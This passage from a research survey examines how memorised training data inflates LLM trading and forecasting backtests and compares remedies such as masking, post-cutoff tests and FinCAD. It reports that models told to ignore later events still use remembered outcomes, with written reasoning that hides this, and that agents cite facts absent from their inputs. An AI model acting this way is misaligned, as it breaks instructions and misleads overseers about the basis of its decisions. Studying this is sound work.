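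Returns can fall after a training cutoff even when memory plays no part. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on 598 earnings announcements by the companies in rta-bench-1 and compared them with a rule that buys every stock shortly before its announcement. The rule earned 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs, nearly all of it in 2020, but lost 61.2 basis points per announcement from July 2026 onwards. If an agent using a model with a June 2026 cutoff had made the same trades, anyone comparing its scores before and after the cutoff would have attributed the drop to memory.

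### Models that fail the check without a leak

Yes-or-no forecasting questions allow a cleaner test than portfolios, because a crowd's forecast shows how hard each question was. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) collected 1,646 such questions from sites including Polymarket and Metaculus. They measured each forecast's squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model's score is the crowd's squared error minus the model's, so a positive score means the model beat the crowd.

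One study scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. It then split each model's questions at the middle date. Four of the five models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, scored significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, which would have counted as contamination under the usual check.

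The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest span of questions. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models on that span, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how much time the questions cover rather than on the model. The result also makes it unlikely that any developer reported a cutoff earlier than the real one, because that developer's model should have kept a larger gap than the others.

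Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, meaning that a model knows more about the months close to its cutoff. The mix of questions may also have changed over time, and neither explanation involves the model remembering outcomes.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were more accurate, by 0.05 to 0.26, on forecasting questions that resolved before their training cutoffs, and treats the difference as contamination. Contamination probably explains some of it, since the training data could have included the outcomes, but the models would also have had more recent background information for the older questions, which would raise accuracy too.

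### Why more data do not help

Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage, their term for memory of the outcome. Recency is the legitimate advantage of having training data from shortly before the event. For example, a model with a December 2025 cutoff may know the candidates and polls for an election in January 2026, but much less about one in October 2026. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, so comparing scores before and after it cannot separate their effects.

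Let m be the model's average squared error on questions from before the cutoff, and m₀ the error it would have made using only legitimate knowledge. The inflation is the difference between them:

B = m₀ − m

The backtest reveals m but not m₀. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage never makes the average error worse and that it stops at the cutoff. Since a squared error can't exceed 1, m₀ must lie between m and 1, so

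0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m

By the theorem, every value in this interval is consistent with the scores, and more data do not shrink the interval. For example, suppose a model's error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. If its error before the cutoff would also have been 0.15 without contamination, there is no inflation and the whole gap comes from recency. If it would have been 0.20, the inflation is 0.05. If the older questions were harder and it would have been 0.24, the inflation is 0.09. All three cases produce the same scores. Testing another 10,000 questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not show which case is true.

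The upper end of the interval, 0.85 in this example, is unrealistic because the honest forecasts would have to be certain and wrong every time. A forecaster who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25, so a more sensible limit for the inflation is about 0.10, which is still twice the observed gap.

Equal scores on both sides of the cutoff don't rule out contamination either, because the older questions may be harder and memory may make up the difference. The way researchers write the questions can also hide contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written from research papers, even when the papers were provably contaminated.

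### How much a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a partial memory as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w is 0 if the model remembers nothing and 1 if it remembers the outcome fully. If the model would forecast 0.6 without memory for an event that happens, w = 0.5 moves the forecast halfway to 1, giving 0.8. The squared error falls by 0.12, from 0.16 to 0.04. Full recall would reduce it by 0.16, so w = 0.5 produces three quarters of the improvement that full recall would.

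In general, if b₀ is the squared error of the honest forecast, the gain is

gain = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Even a weight of 0.3 provides 51% of the full gain. Memory reduces the error most when the outcome was a surprise. If the honest forecast was 0.95 and the event happened, full recall reduces the error by only 0.0025. If the honest forecast was 0.2, it reduces the error by 0.64. A model that remembers a few shocks can therefore gain more than one that remembers many predictable outcomes, so the share of questions a model remembers does not reliably indicate how much its score is inflated. The formula leaves out false memories, which would pull the forecast away from the outcome.

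### Two ways to measure the inflation

Measuring the inflation requires information from outside the scores, such as the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move away from the training data, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden jump in error at the cutoff therefore points to leakage. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

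Suppose a model has these average errors in the three months on either side of its cutoff:

| Month | 3 before | 2 before | 1 before | 1 after | 2 after | 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The average error is 0.13 before the cutoff and 0.19 after it, a gap of 0.06. But the error rises by 0.01 a month on both sides, and the midpoints of the two periods are three months apart, so this trend accounts for 0.03 of the gap. Extending the two trend lines to the cutoff gives an error of 0.145 just before it and 0.175 just after, so the estimated leakage is 0.03.

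The jump in scores at the cutoff measures leakage only if the researcher knows the cutoff date and nothing else, such as the kind of questions, changes abruptly there. Even then, it measures leakage only near the cutoff, where the jump may be unusually small. Little text about the last events before the cutoff may have reached the training data, and some outcomes from just after it may already have been obvious, such as an election with decisive polls. Estimating how much leakage inflated scores over the whole earlier period requires extending the trend in scores after the cutoff backwards, which can be very unreliable. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 percentage points, depending on the shape of the trend and the length of the period.

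The other option is to compare the model with a control, a model that cannot know any of the outcomes because its own cutoff is earlier. Suppose the control's error rises from 0.17 to 0.20 over the same six months:

B = (0.19 − 0.13) − (0.20 − 0.17) = 0.03

The corrected error for the earlier period is 0.13 + 0.03, or 0.16. This method is called difference-in-differences. The control may be better or worse than the tested model overall, because the method uses only the change in each model's error. However, without leakage, both models' errors would have to change by the same amount between the two periods. A very weak control might have an error of 0.24 in both periods, and the method would then wrongly attribute the tested model's entire gap of 0.06 to leakage. Good controls are hard to find because a model with an earlier cutoff is usually also older and weaker.

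### Tests with planted leaks

To check these methods, Zhang and Stadie created a leak of known size. They further trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on the same general text, plus news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents included the outcomes for only one of the copies. Each question's document appeared a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 64. All the questions had resolved before a made-up cutoff in April 2026.

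The leak had no significant effect on questions without documents. One document improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 copies improved it by 0.063. With 64 copies, the gain rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula correctly predicted a larger gain on harder questions, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest ones.

At the made-up cutoff, the copy with the leak had a jump of 0.052, while the clean copy's jump of 0.012 was not significant. The method therefore found the leak at the right date. The usual before-and-after check also distinguished the copies, with a gap of 0.053 for the one with the leak and 0.001 for the clean one. The experiment confirms that a leak produces a jump, but it doesn't recreate the recency problem that made the check misleading for the four leading models.

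The jump was also larger than the inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question. Most of the leaked outcomes were "no", so the model became more inclined to answer "no" to every question. This raised its error little before the cutoff but more afterwards, when "yes" outcomes were more common. A jump can therefore reveal contamination, but its size may not be the right amount to subtract from a score.

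### Results on leading models

Zhang and Stadie then compared five models with GPT-5, a control they had chosen before looking at the results. All five had scored better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, but after the correction none of these gaps was significantly positive. The choice of control mattered almost as much as the correction. Qwen3.5's gap fell from 0.060 to 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control, but only to 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

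These results don't show that the models were free of contamination. The tests could reliably detect only score inflation of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, so they could have missed a leak as large as most of the false gaps in the first experiment. For Qwen3.5, the July 2025 boundary also fell within the plausible training period, so equal leakage before and after it would have cancelled out.

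Tests for a jump at the cutoff gave one positive result. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with those that two earlier OpenAI models had submitted before the questions resolved. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and some jumps at dates without a cutoff were also significant, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty. Still, none of those jumps was larger than 0.048.

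The method also detected jumps in an older programming test, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 9 percentage points relative to newer models at their own cutoffs. Neither showed a significant jump at any other date tested.

### From questions to portfolios

A portfolio return is harder to correct for contamination than a forecast. If a long-only agent returned 20% in a year, its return without contamination could have been anything from a total loss to 20%, so contamination could have added anywhere from 0 to 120 percentage points. For a Sharpe ratio, the amount added has no upper limit, because the ratio without contamination could be arbitrarily low.

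The partial-memory formula doesn't carry over to trading either, because it depends on squaring the error. If an agent buys whenever it thinks a stock is more likely to rise than fall, a faint memory that moves its estimate from 49% to 51% is enough to make it buy. A memory that moves the estimate from 60% to 80% has no effect on the trade unless the agent buys more when it is more confident.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, Zhang and Stadie give a different formula. Memory raises the success rate by w × (1 − p₀), where p₀ is the success rate without recall and w is the chance that the model reproduces a remembered answer. The same reasoning applies to the share of trades that make money. If an agent would be right on 55% of its trades without recall, and it recalls the answer on 20% of them, its success rate rises by 9 points to 64%. Halving the share of recalled answers would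 halve this gain. The formula doesn't measure how much money the extra successes earn, which depends on the size of the price moves.

A portfolio also has no crowd forecast that could be used to adjust for difficulty. The closest substitute is the return of a comparator that holds the same stocks on the same days, with a further correction for exposures ("Separating stock selection from market exposure"). Even with this adjustment, a change at the cutoff is hard to detect because a portfolio has only one return a day. If an agent's return relative to its comparator has a yearly volatility of 10%, its quarterly volatility is about 5%, and the difference between two quarters has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from chance alone. The relative return would have to fall by about 14 points from one quarter to the next to be statistically significant.

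Using longer periods reduces noise but includes days far from the cutoff, when the market may have been different. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, discuss this problem for tests that look for a jump at a point in time. They also warn that estimates can be biased if the researcher ignores how each observation depends on earlier ones.

A control model avoids some of these problems, but it has to trade actively enough to be comparable. Benhenda tested three commercial models, called Pitinf, with a stated cutoff of January 2020. Their returns relative to buying and holding changed by 0.3 to 1.3 points between 2021 and 2024. The smallest model earned almost exactly the buy-and-hold return in both periods, so it is weak evidence of how an active agent's return would have changed. The largest is a better control because it beat buying and holding by 6.0 points in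 2021 and 7.3 in 2024. Its stable results make memory a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek's drop of 21.8 points, though they come from just five stocks and two half-years.

*TradingMoE* (2026) repeats a 2025 cryptocurrency test with Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, in place of the newer Qwen3.5-9B, and reports only a modest difference in performance. If the newer model was better at trading and also remembered 2025, both should have raised its return, so the small difference suggests that memory added little. But if the newer model was worse at this task, a gain from memory could have offset its weaker trading.

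Scoring individual trades gives far more observations than scoring a portfolio. The agent can also serve as its own control if it makes each decision twice, once with the company's name and once without. Wang did this for the earnings announcements. Before the model's cutoff, a multi-step reasoning agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 30.3 basis points more per announcement with names than without them (95% interval 16.5 to 46.2). After the cutoff, it earned 22.0 basis points less with names (95% interval −44.9 to +0.2). Both versions traded the same stocks on the same days, so a change in the market alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

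This is stronger evidence of memory than a drop in returns, but it comes from one run of one agent. For the other three models tested on both sides of their cutoffs, names changed the result by no more than 7 basis points in either period. The comparison also depends on the blind version hiding the company well enough to prevent recall, without removing knowledge a real investor would have had.

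## Keeping the model's memory out of its decisions

Nobody can say exactly how much memory added to a return, so many researchers try to stop it from affecting the trades. They tell the model to ignore later events, hide from it what it is trading, test it on dates it can't know about, or change the model itself, but each remedy limits what the test can show.

### Telling the model to ignore the future

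The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, such as "use only knowledge available before March 2019". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's training cutoff, and 276 resolved after every cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, when none of the questions had resolved. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

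The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the groups. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. These percentages don't measure memory exactly, because the older questions may have been easier.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids that problem. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek's squared error on them was 0.136, lower than GPT-5.1's 0.204, although DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions after both cutoffs (0.23 against 0.21). DeepSeek may have remembered the outcomes or just known more about the months before them. The instruction failed in either case, because it prohibited using both kinds of knowledge.

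Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered made little difference. When asked to do this, models trained specifically to reason had a gap of 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning mentioned nothing from after January 2023. An agent's decisions can therefore draw on memory even when its stated reasons show no sign of it.

*ExAnte* (2025) also found leakage in GPT, Gemini and Claude models under several kinds of prompt, in tests that included stock market data. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that prompts did not reliably reduce leakage, and that training a model to check its answers against the cutoff reduced it most. Models leaked in 40% of answers when the event came one day after the simulated cutoff, which is always the gap for an agent that trades daily, and in 28% when it came 30 days after.

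Zhu and colleagues cite *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that instructions fail, but *OracleProto* takes that finding from the first two studies above. KTD-Fin provides its own example. Its prompt tells the agent to rely only on the prompt and the tools, yet in named runs the agent still justified trades with company facts that appeared in neither.

### Hiding names and dates

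Masking removes the clues that could trigger a memory. KTD-Fin has four levels of it, and Zhu and colleagues print some of the reasons Step-3.5-Flash gave at each level:

| Level | What the agent sees | Part of a stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Real ticker and date | "defensive utility" |
| Stock hidden | Alias and real date | "fundamental support remains strong" |
| Date hidden | Real ticker and day number | "rare-earth sector" |
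| Blind | Alias and day number | "low volatility 0.0255" |

Only the last reason could have come from the data, which consist of prices, trading volume and figures computed from them. With the stock hidden, the model still wrote about fundamentals, but in phrases that would fit any company. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ticker brings in more outside knowledge than the date does. They print only three or four reasons per level, which illustrate the difference but are too few to measure it.

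News is harder to mask than prices. In headlines, rta-bench-1's harness also has to mask well-known products and executives. It rebases every stock's price to 100 on the first day and scales the dollar amounts in headlines to match. If a stock trades at $400 and an analyst's target is $500, the agent might see a price of 120 and a target of 150. The target is still 25% above the price, but neither number identifies the stock.

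Masking can fail if it misses a single identifying word. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) masked only the company each question was about. One of their headlines reports merger talks between the chip makers AMD and Xilinx. With AMD masked, the headline still names Xilinx, so a model that has read about the merger can easily fill in AMD.

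*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) applies masking to the whole S&P 500. In its system, BlindTrade, four language-model agents score the masked stocks, a neural network combines the scores, and a separately trained program sets the portfolio weights. From January to August 2025, BlindTrade averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 over 20 seeds, compared with 0.64 for SPY. When Jeon and Lee replaced the agents' scores with plain technical indicators, the ratio was still 1.14, so most of the result does not depend on the language model.

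Jeon and Lee also shuffled the predictions among the stocks, and the predictions' weak correlation with later returns disappeared. They treat this as evidence that the signal is legitimate, but remembered outcomes would also stop predicting returns if they were assigned to the wrong stocks. Their main experiments don't include a run with the stocks' names left visible, which would have shown how much the masking changed the results.

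### Attempts to undo the mask

Zhu and colleagues tested their mask by giving ten leading models up to 200 samples each of the data a blind agent sees. The models had five guesses at the stock and also tried to name the date.

| | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Stock among five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date within seven trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Both | 1.5% | 0.0% |

They conclude from the last row that little information gets through. But an agent doesn't need to identify both the stock and the date to benefit from what it remembers. If it recognises only the date, it can hold cash before a crash. GLM-5.1 found the approximate date about eight times as often as it would by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best joint result, found the stock in 8.6% of cases and the date in 14.7%. If those successes were independent, it would find both in about 1.3% of cases, close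 to the actual 1.5%. The joint rate is low mainly because two difficult guesses must both be right.

A real run may also reveal more than a single sample, because the agent can follow the same alias for a long time, up to 548 trading days in KTD-Fin's main test. Famous periods are especially hard to disguise, because prices have to keep their shape to be useful. A market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days looks like early 2020 even when day numbers replace the dates. Researchers should repeat the attack on the periods and models they test, using data from several points in a run, and report its success rates for stocks and dates separately.

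### What the names change

For Step-3.5-Flash with tools, masking hardly changed the returns. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models, using the same ten periods of about 43 trading days and three seeds:

| Model | Named return | Blind return | Named turnover | Blind turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | 31.3 | 33.7 |
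| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | 21.4 | 73.5 |

All three models did 1.0 to 1.3 points worse without names. Trading costs, rather than lost memory, would account for most of Claude Opus 4.7's drop, because it also traded more than three times as much. KTD-Fin's turnover counts purchases and sales separately, and each costs 0.1% on average, so the extra 52 units of turnover cost about 5.2% a year, or 0.9 points over 43 days. The other two models traded only slightly more, so costs don't explain their results. The published medians have no intervals, so it is unclear how much of these differences is chance.

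rta-bench-1 has more pairs. Wang compared 43 named runs with blind runs of the same model, period and seed. The named runs returned 1.3 points more on average and had a market beta 0.21 higher. Their beta was higher in 38 of the 43 pairs, but they had no more significant alphas than the blind runs.

The agents therefore held more stock when they saw real names, but they did not choose stocks measurably better. Familiar names may make a model more willing to buy. Memory of the market's direction is an unlikely reason, because about a third of the pairs are from 2022, when a model that remembered the falling market should have held less stock, yet the beta was lower with real names in only five of all the pairs.

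### The objection that masking removes too much

Masking stops an agent from using legitimate knowledge as well as its memory of what happened next. An investor in February 2020 knew that airlines carry passengers and that Zoom sells video-call software. A blind agent that sees only prices doesn't know which stock is which, so it can't reason that a travel ban will hurt airlines and help Zoom. A low return in a blind test may therefore understate how well the agent would perform in real use, where it sees every name.

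Glasserman and Lin found in 2023 that the knowledge lost by hiding company names can be a distraction. They had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company, using either the company's real name or "Blahblahblah" in its place. They then simulated buying the stock after good news and selling it short after bad news. On headlines from January 2015 to September 2021, which fell within the model's training period, the strategy earned more with the names hidden. The advantage was largest for big companies, about which the model had the most information.

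They reason that remembering the next day's price move can only help, so the model's general knowledge of the company must have hurt more than that memory helped. For example, the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neutral, but a model that knows Google did well in 2019 may call it good news. On headlines from after the training period, hiding names no longer gave a significant advantage overall, which suggests that much of the distraction came from vague knowledge of the future.

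This weakens the objection for short-term trades on headlines, because a headline already contains most of what the model has to judge. The objection may still hold for an agent that manages a portfolio for a year. The test also used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and its simulated trades ignored costs. Still, the finding shows that a named run can earn less than a blind run even if the model remembers the period, so equal returns are weak evidence that memory played no part.

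Researchers can restore some of the blind agent's lost knowledge by giving it general facts that were known at the time. For example, rta-bench-1 lists each stock's sector. A fuller description, such as "a large maker of electric cars", would restore more knowledge but practically identify the company.

A better way to separate memory from legitimate knowledge is to make named and blind runs both before and after the training cutoff, as in the test on earnings announcements. After the cutoff, names can contribute only legitimate knowledge or distraction, so if names help more before the cutoff than after it, the extra gain points to memory. This assumes that legitimate knowledge was equally useful in both periods, and detecting a small difference takes many pairs.

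### Trading only after the cutoff

If every day of the test comes after the model's cutoff, the agent can see real company names and still has no outcomes to remember. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents this way. Each agent started with $100,000 and traded 20 of the largest stocks in the Dow Jones index over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. Each morning it reviewed all 20 stocks and their recent news, checked the fundamentals of the ones it selected, and decided whether to increase, reduce or keep each position. The benchmark was a portfolio of equal amounts of all 20 stocks, bought on the first day and held.

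According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat the comparator, but in the results table 8 of the 13 models returned more than the comparator's 0.4%, up to 2.5%. All 13 had a smaller maximum drawdown. The differences are small. Kimi-K2 beat the comparator by an average of 1.5 points over three runs, but the standard deviation between its runs was 1.7 points.

A test period that comes after one model's training cutoff may fall before a newer model's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a training cutoff of January 2026, so it may remember all of StockBench's 2025 period. Chen and colleagues plan to keep moving the period forward, but scores from a new period aren't comparable with the old ones unless someone reruns the older models on it. A comparison of several models also has to start after the latest of their cutoffs. If developers release models with later cutoffs every few months, the shared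 test period never gets long enough to include both a rising and a falling market.

The stated cutoff may also be wrong or missing. A stricter rule is to start the test on the model's release date, since its weights can't contain anything written later. Live arenas follow this rule automatically (see "Trading live instead of replaying the past").

Choosing late dates does nothing about input leaks, such as those from web search. Ma and colleagues accept a forecasting question only if the model's cutoff comes before the simulated date of the forecast. Their harness also limits web searches to pages dated before the question resolved, and a second model removes results that contain later information. They tested four models on 300 questions with different parts of this protection:

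| Model | No search | Search filtered by date and content | Search filtered by date only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |

With only the date filter, scores were 15 to 16 points higher on a 100-point scale than with both the date and content filters. That difference is larger than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. The content filter removed more than half of the search results, including some legitimate ones, so not all of the difference is leakage. Even with both filters, 1.37% of 10,000 sampled results revealed facts from after the simulated date.

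### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before 2015 cannot remember the market of 2016. In 2023, Glasserman and Lin thought it computationally infeasible to retrain a language model for each test period. Researchers have since built models trained only on text from before a set date, including the chronologically consistent models of 2025 and DatedGPT of 2026. Benhenda's tests used the commercial Pitinf models.

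The most direct way to keep a model's memory out of its decisions is to train it only on text from before the trading date. This removes the outcomes but keeps real company names and everything an investor could have read about them at the time. A ten-year backtest needs a series of these models, or the agent will trade in 2024 with knowledge that ends in 2015. They are much weaker than current models because each learns from less text and research groups can rarely afford to train at the scale of the leading companies.

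Results from a weaker model may not apply to a stronger one. If an agent using a small model trained on text up to 2015 loses money in 2016, an agent using Claude or GPT might still have traded well with the same information. The approach suits questions about a method, such as whether reading news adds anything to price data. It depends on correct dates for all the training text, including the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions.

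### Subtracting the memory from the answer

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the model's weights alone and change how it generates its answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score and then turns the scores into probabilities. Their method, FinCAD, computes the scores twice, once from the full prompt with the market data and once from a prompt that contains only the stock, the date and a request to recall what happened. It then combines them:

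adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1 when given the data, but scores of 3 and 0 from memory alone. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 for "buy" and 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 for "sell". If these were the only two words, the probability of "buy" would fall from 73% to 27%.

The strength α differs by stock and date. Before each decision, FinCAD prompts the model to say whether the stock went up or down after that date and measures how confident it is. If the model is more confident than usual for that stock, α rises; otherwise α is zero. FinCAD also reduces α when the model is equally confident about a stock on every date, because Li and colleagues regard a constant belief such as "Nvidia is a strong company" as legitimate. But in a backtest of 2012, that belief may reflect Nvidia's later success,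 and FinCAD does not remove it.

The tests covered five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and five famous technology stocks. With Qwen2.5-14B, the correction reduced the agent's final account for 2010 to 2020 by 45% on average. For Nvidia, an initial $100,000 grew to $237,000 with the correction, compared with $1,089,000 without it. In 2025, after the cutoff, the correction left three of the five accounts unchanged and made the other two slightly larger.

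The lower returns are consistent with less use of memory, but interfering with a model's decisions could also make it trade worse. The stable results for 2025 don't rule this out, because α was zero on most of those days and the method changed little. Even without the correction, the Qwen agent earned less than holding the stock in all five cases.

In a more useful check, Li and colleagues compared how eleven models ranked by Sharpe ratio in 2010 to 2020 with how they ranked in 2025, whose outcomes no model could remember.

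| Treatment of the 2010–2020 test | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the usual instruction | 0.779 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Tickers and company names hidden | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore the future | 0.482 |

FinCAD improved the match slightly, while the other two treatments made it worse. The stronger instruction raised the earlier Sharpe ratio for seven of the eleven models, although suppressing useful memories would be expected to lower it. The masking result is little evidence about KTD-Fin or rta-bench-1, because the masking tested here replaced only names and tickers, left the dates visible, and was tested on just one fund, SPY. All these figures come from one seed and one later year, and FinCAD's improvement disappears if Qwen2.5-14B is left out.

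FinCAD needs an extra pass through the model for every word it writes, which roughly doubles the computation. It also needs the scores for all possible words, so it works with open models but not with most commercial ones. Four of the five models lost little general ability, but the fifth, DeepSeek-7B, scored 21 percentage points lower on a test of school mathematics when FinCAD ran at a fixed strength.

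### Trading in invented futures

A model can't remember a market that never existed. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had agents trade in nine invented futures that run from July 2026 to 2035. Each follows a different crisis, such as a sovereign debt crisis, a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz or a pandemic. A team of AI agents wrote the scenarios and set price levels for the end of each stage. A program then generated the daily prices in between by moving towards the next level and adding random noise.

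Two kinds of agent, each with two language models, traded 15 stock indices, commodities, cryptocurrencies and government bond yields. For comparison with an ordinary backtest, Luo and colleagues also replayed each agent's learned strategy on real prices from 2020 to 2026. Agents that ranked higher on real prices tended to rank lower in the simulated futures, with a median rank correlation of −0.80. The agent that came first on real prices came first in only one future. However, with only four agents, a strong correlation could arise by chance. The replay also used the same years in which the agents had developed their strategies, so overfitting could explain the reversal as easily as memory. Luo and colleagues don't claim to separate the two.

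A portfolio rebalanced to equal weights every ten trading days beat the agents in 31 of 36 runs, but this result depends on how the program generated the prices. The rebalanced portfolio gained 70% on average, while the same portfolio without rebalancing gained 22% and beat the agents in 3 runs. The program's random noise kept pulling prices back to a set path, so it was profitable to regularly sell what had risen and buy what had fallen. Luo and colleagues warn that the size of this advantage doesn't carry over to real markets.

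The records of what the agents did are more informative than their returns. In the energy crisis, one agent gained 86% even though its library of trading signals had emptied during the run. Its holdings had drifted towards equal weights, so it kept making money after it stopped doing the research it was built for. An invented market can expose this kind of failure without any risk that the model remembers the prices, but it can't show that an agent would profit in a real market.

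### Which remedy suits which claim

An instruction to ignore the future does no harm in a prompt, but it supports none of these claims by itself.

| Claim | Suitable remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trades well on prices and indicators | Blind runs, with an attempt to undo the mask | Excludes knowledge of the companies |
| The agent reads news well | Blind runs with masked headlines, or dates after the cutoff | Headlines about famous events are hard to disguise |
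| Memory of the period raised the return | Pairs of named and blind runs before and after the cutoff | Needs many runs |
| This model makes good decisions with real names | Dates after the cutoff | Short window that expires for newer models |
| A method would have worked over many years | Models trained only on text up to each date | Weaker models, and a new one for each period |
| An open model's past results rely less on recalled outcomes | FinCAD | Removes only part of the memory |
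| The agent keeps working as designed in an unfamiliar crisis | Invented futures | Returns depend on how the prices were made |

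## Separating stock selection from market exposure

SPY lost 18.6% in 2022. In rta-bench-1's blind runs, all six models did better than that on average, and two made a small profit. But on a typical day that year, the agents held only 44% of their money in stocks. Holding half the money in SPY and half in cash would have halved the loss, so losing less than a falling index does not by itself show skill.

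Wang measured how much a cash rule alone can change a return. In a separate experiment with nine stocks and index funds, GPT-5.6 Luna traded with and without an instruction to keep half the portfolio in cash. The instruction raised its return by 24.3 percentage points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020. Someone who saw only the 2022 result might mistake the effect of holding cash for better stock selection.

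To find out whether an agent picks stocks well, researchers subtract the part of its return that came from its exposures. They can do this using the portfolio's daily returns or its individual holdings.

### Regressing the daily returns

A factor is a source of return that many stocks share, such as a rise in the whole market or in growth companies. A regression finds the combination of factors that best matches the agent's daily returns. Wang uses four:

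r(t) − rf(t) = α + b₁ × market(t) + b₂ × size(t) + b₃ × growth(t) + b₄ × momentum(t) + e(t)

- r(t) is the portfolio's return on day t, and rf(t) is the risk-free rate for that day.
- market(t) is SPY's return minus rf(t).
- size(t) is the return of small companies minus SPY's.
- growth(t) is the return of the Nasdaq 100 minus SPY's.
- momentum(t) is the return of the third of the stock list that had risen most in recent months, minus the return of the third that had risen least.
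- b₁ to b₄ are the portfolio's exposures to the factors, and b₁ is its market beta.
- α is the average daily return that the exposures don't explain. Multiplying it by 252 gives the yearly alpha.
- e(t) is the rest of the day's return, which averages zero.

Suppose the regression gives a market beta of 0.8, a growth exposure of 0.5 and zero for the other two. These exposures match a portfolio with 50% in a Nasdaq 100 fund, 30% in SPY and 20% in cash. If the Nasdaq fund beat the risk-free rate by 20 percentage points that year and SPY beat it by 10, the portfolio beat it by 13. An agent that beat it by 14 points has an alpha of 1 point. Subtracting only the market's part, 0.8 × 10, would have given an apparent alpha of 6 points.

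GPT-5.6 Luna's blind runs of 2022 show the same effect. They lost 3.7% on average with a market beta of 0.29. Ignoring interest, market exposure at that beta would have lost about 5.4%, so the agent seems to have gained 1.7 points from its choices. But its four-factor alpha averaged −3.0% a year. Most of the agents leaned away from growth stocks in a year when the Nasdaq 100 fell by about a third, and the four-factor regression attributes the losses they avoided this way to factor exposure rather than stock selection.

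### Splitting the return stock by stock

Zhu and colleagues start from the stocks instead. For each day of KTD-Fin's test, they fit this equation across the stocks in the universe:

r(i,t) = f(t) + x(i,1,t−1) × λ(1,t) + … + x(i,9,t−1) × λ(9,t) + ε(i,t)

Here r(i,t) is the return of stock i from one close to the next, and f(t) is the return common to all stocks that day. The exposure x(i,k,t−1) measures how strongly stock i showed style k before day t began, in standard deviations from the average stock. The style return λ(k,t) is the extra return that day per standard deviation of exposure to style k. The remainder, ε(i,t), is the part of the return specific to stock i. The nine styles include momentum, volatility, how hard the stock is to trade and how close it is to its highest price of the past year.

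Suppose the common return is 1.0% and each standard deviation of momentum earns another 0.4%. A stock with a momentum exposure of 1.5, and no other exposures, should gain 1.6%. If it gains only 1.2%, its remainder is −0.4%. The stock beat the average stock but did worse than its momentum predicted. If the agent has 10% of its portfolio in this stock, the day's return includes 0.10 points from the common part, 0.06 from style and −0.04 from selection. Adding up the last part over all holdings gives the day's selection alpha:

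selection(t) = Σ w(i,t−1) × ε(i,t)

where w(i,t−1) is the share of the portfolio in stock i at the previous close.

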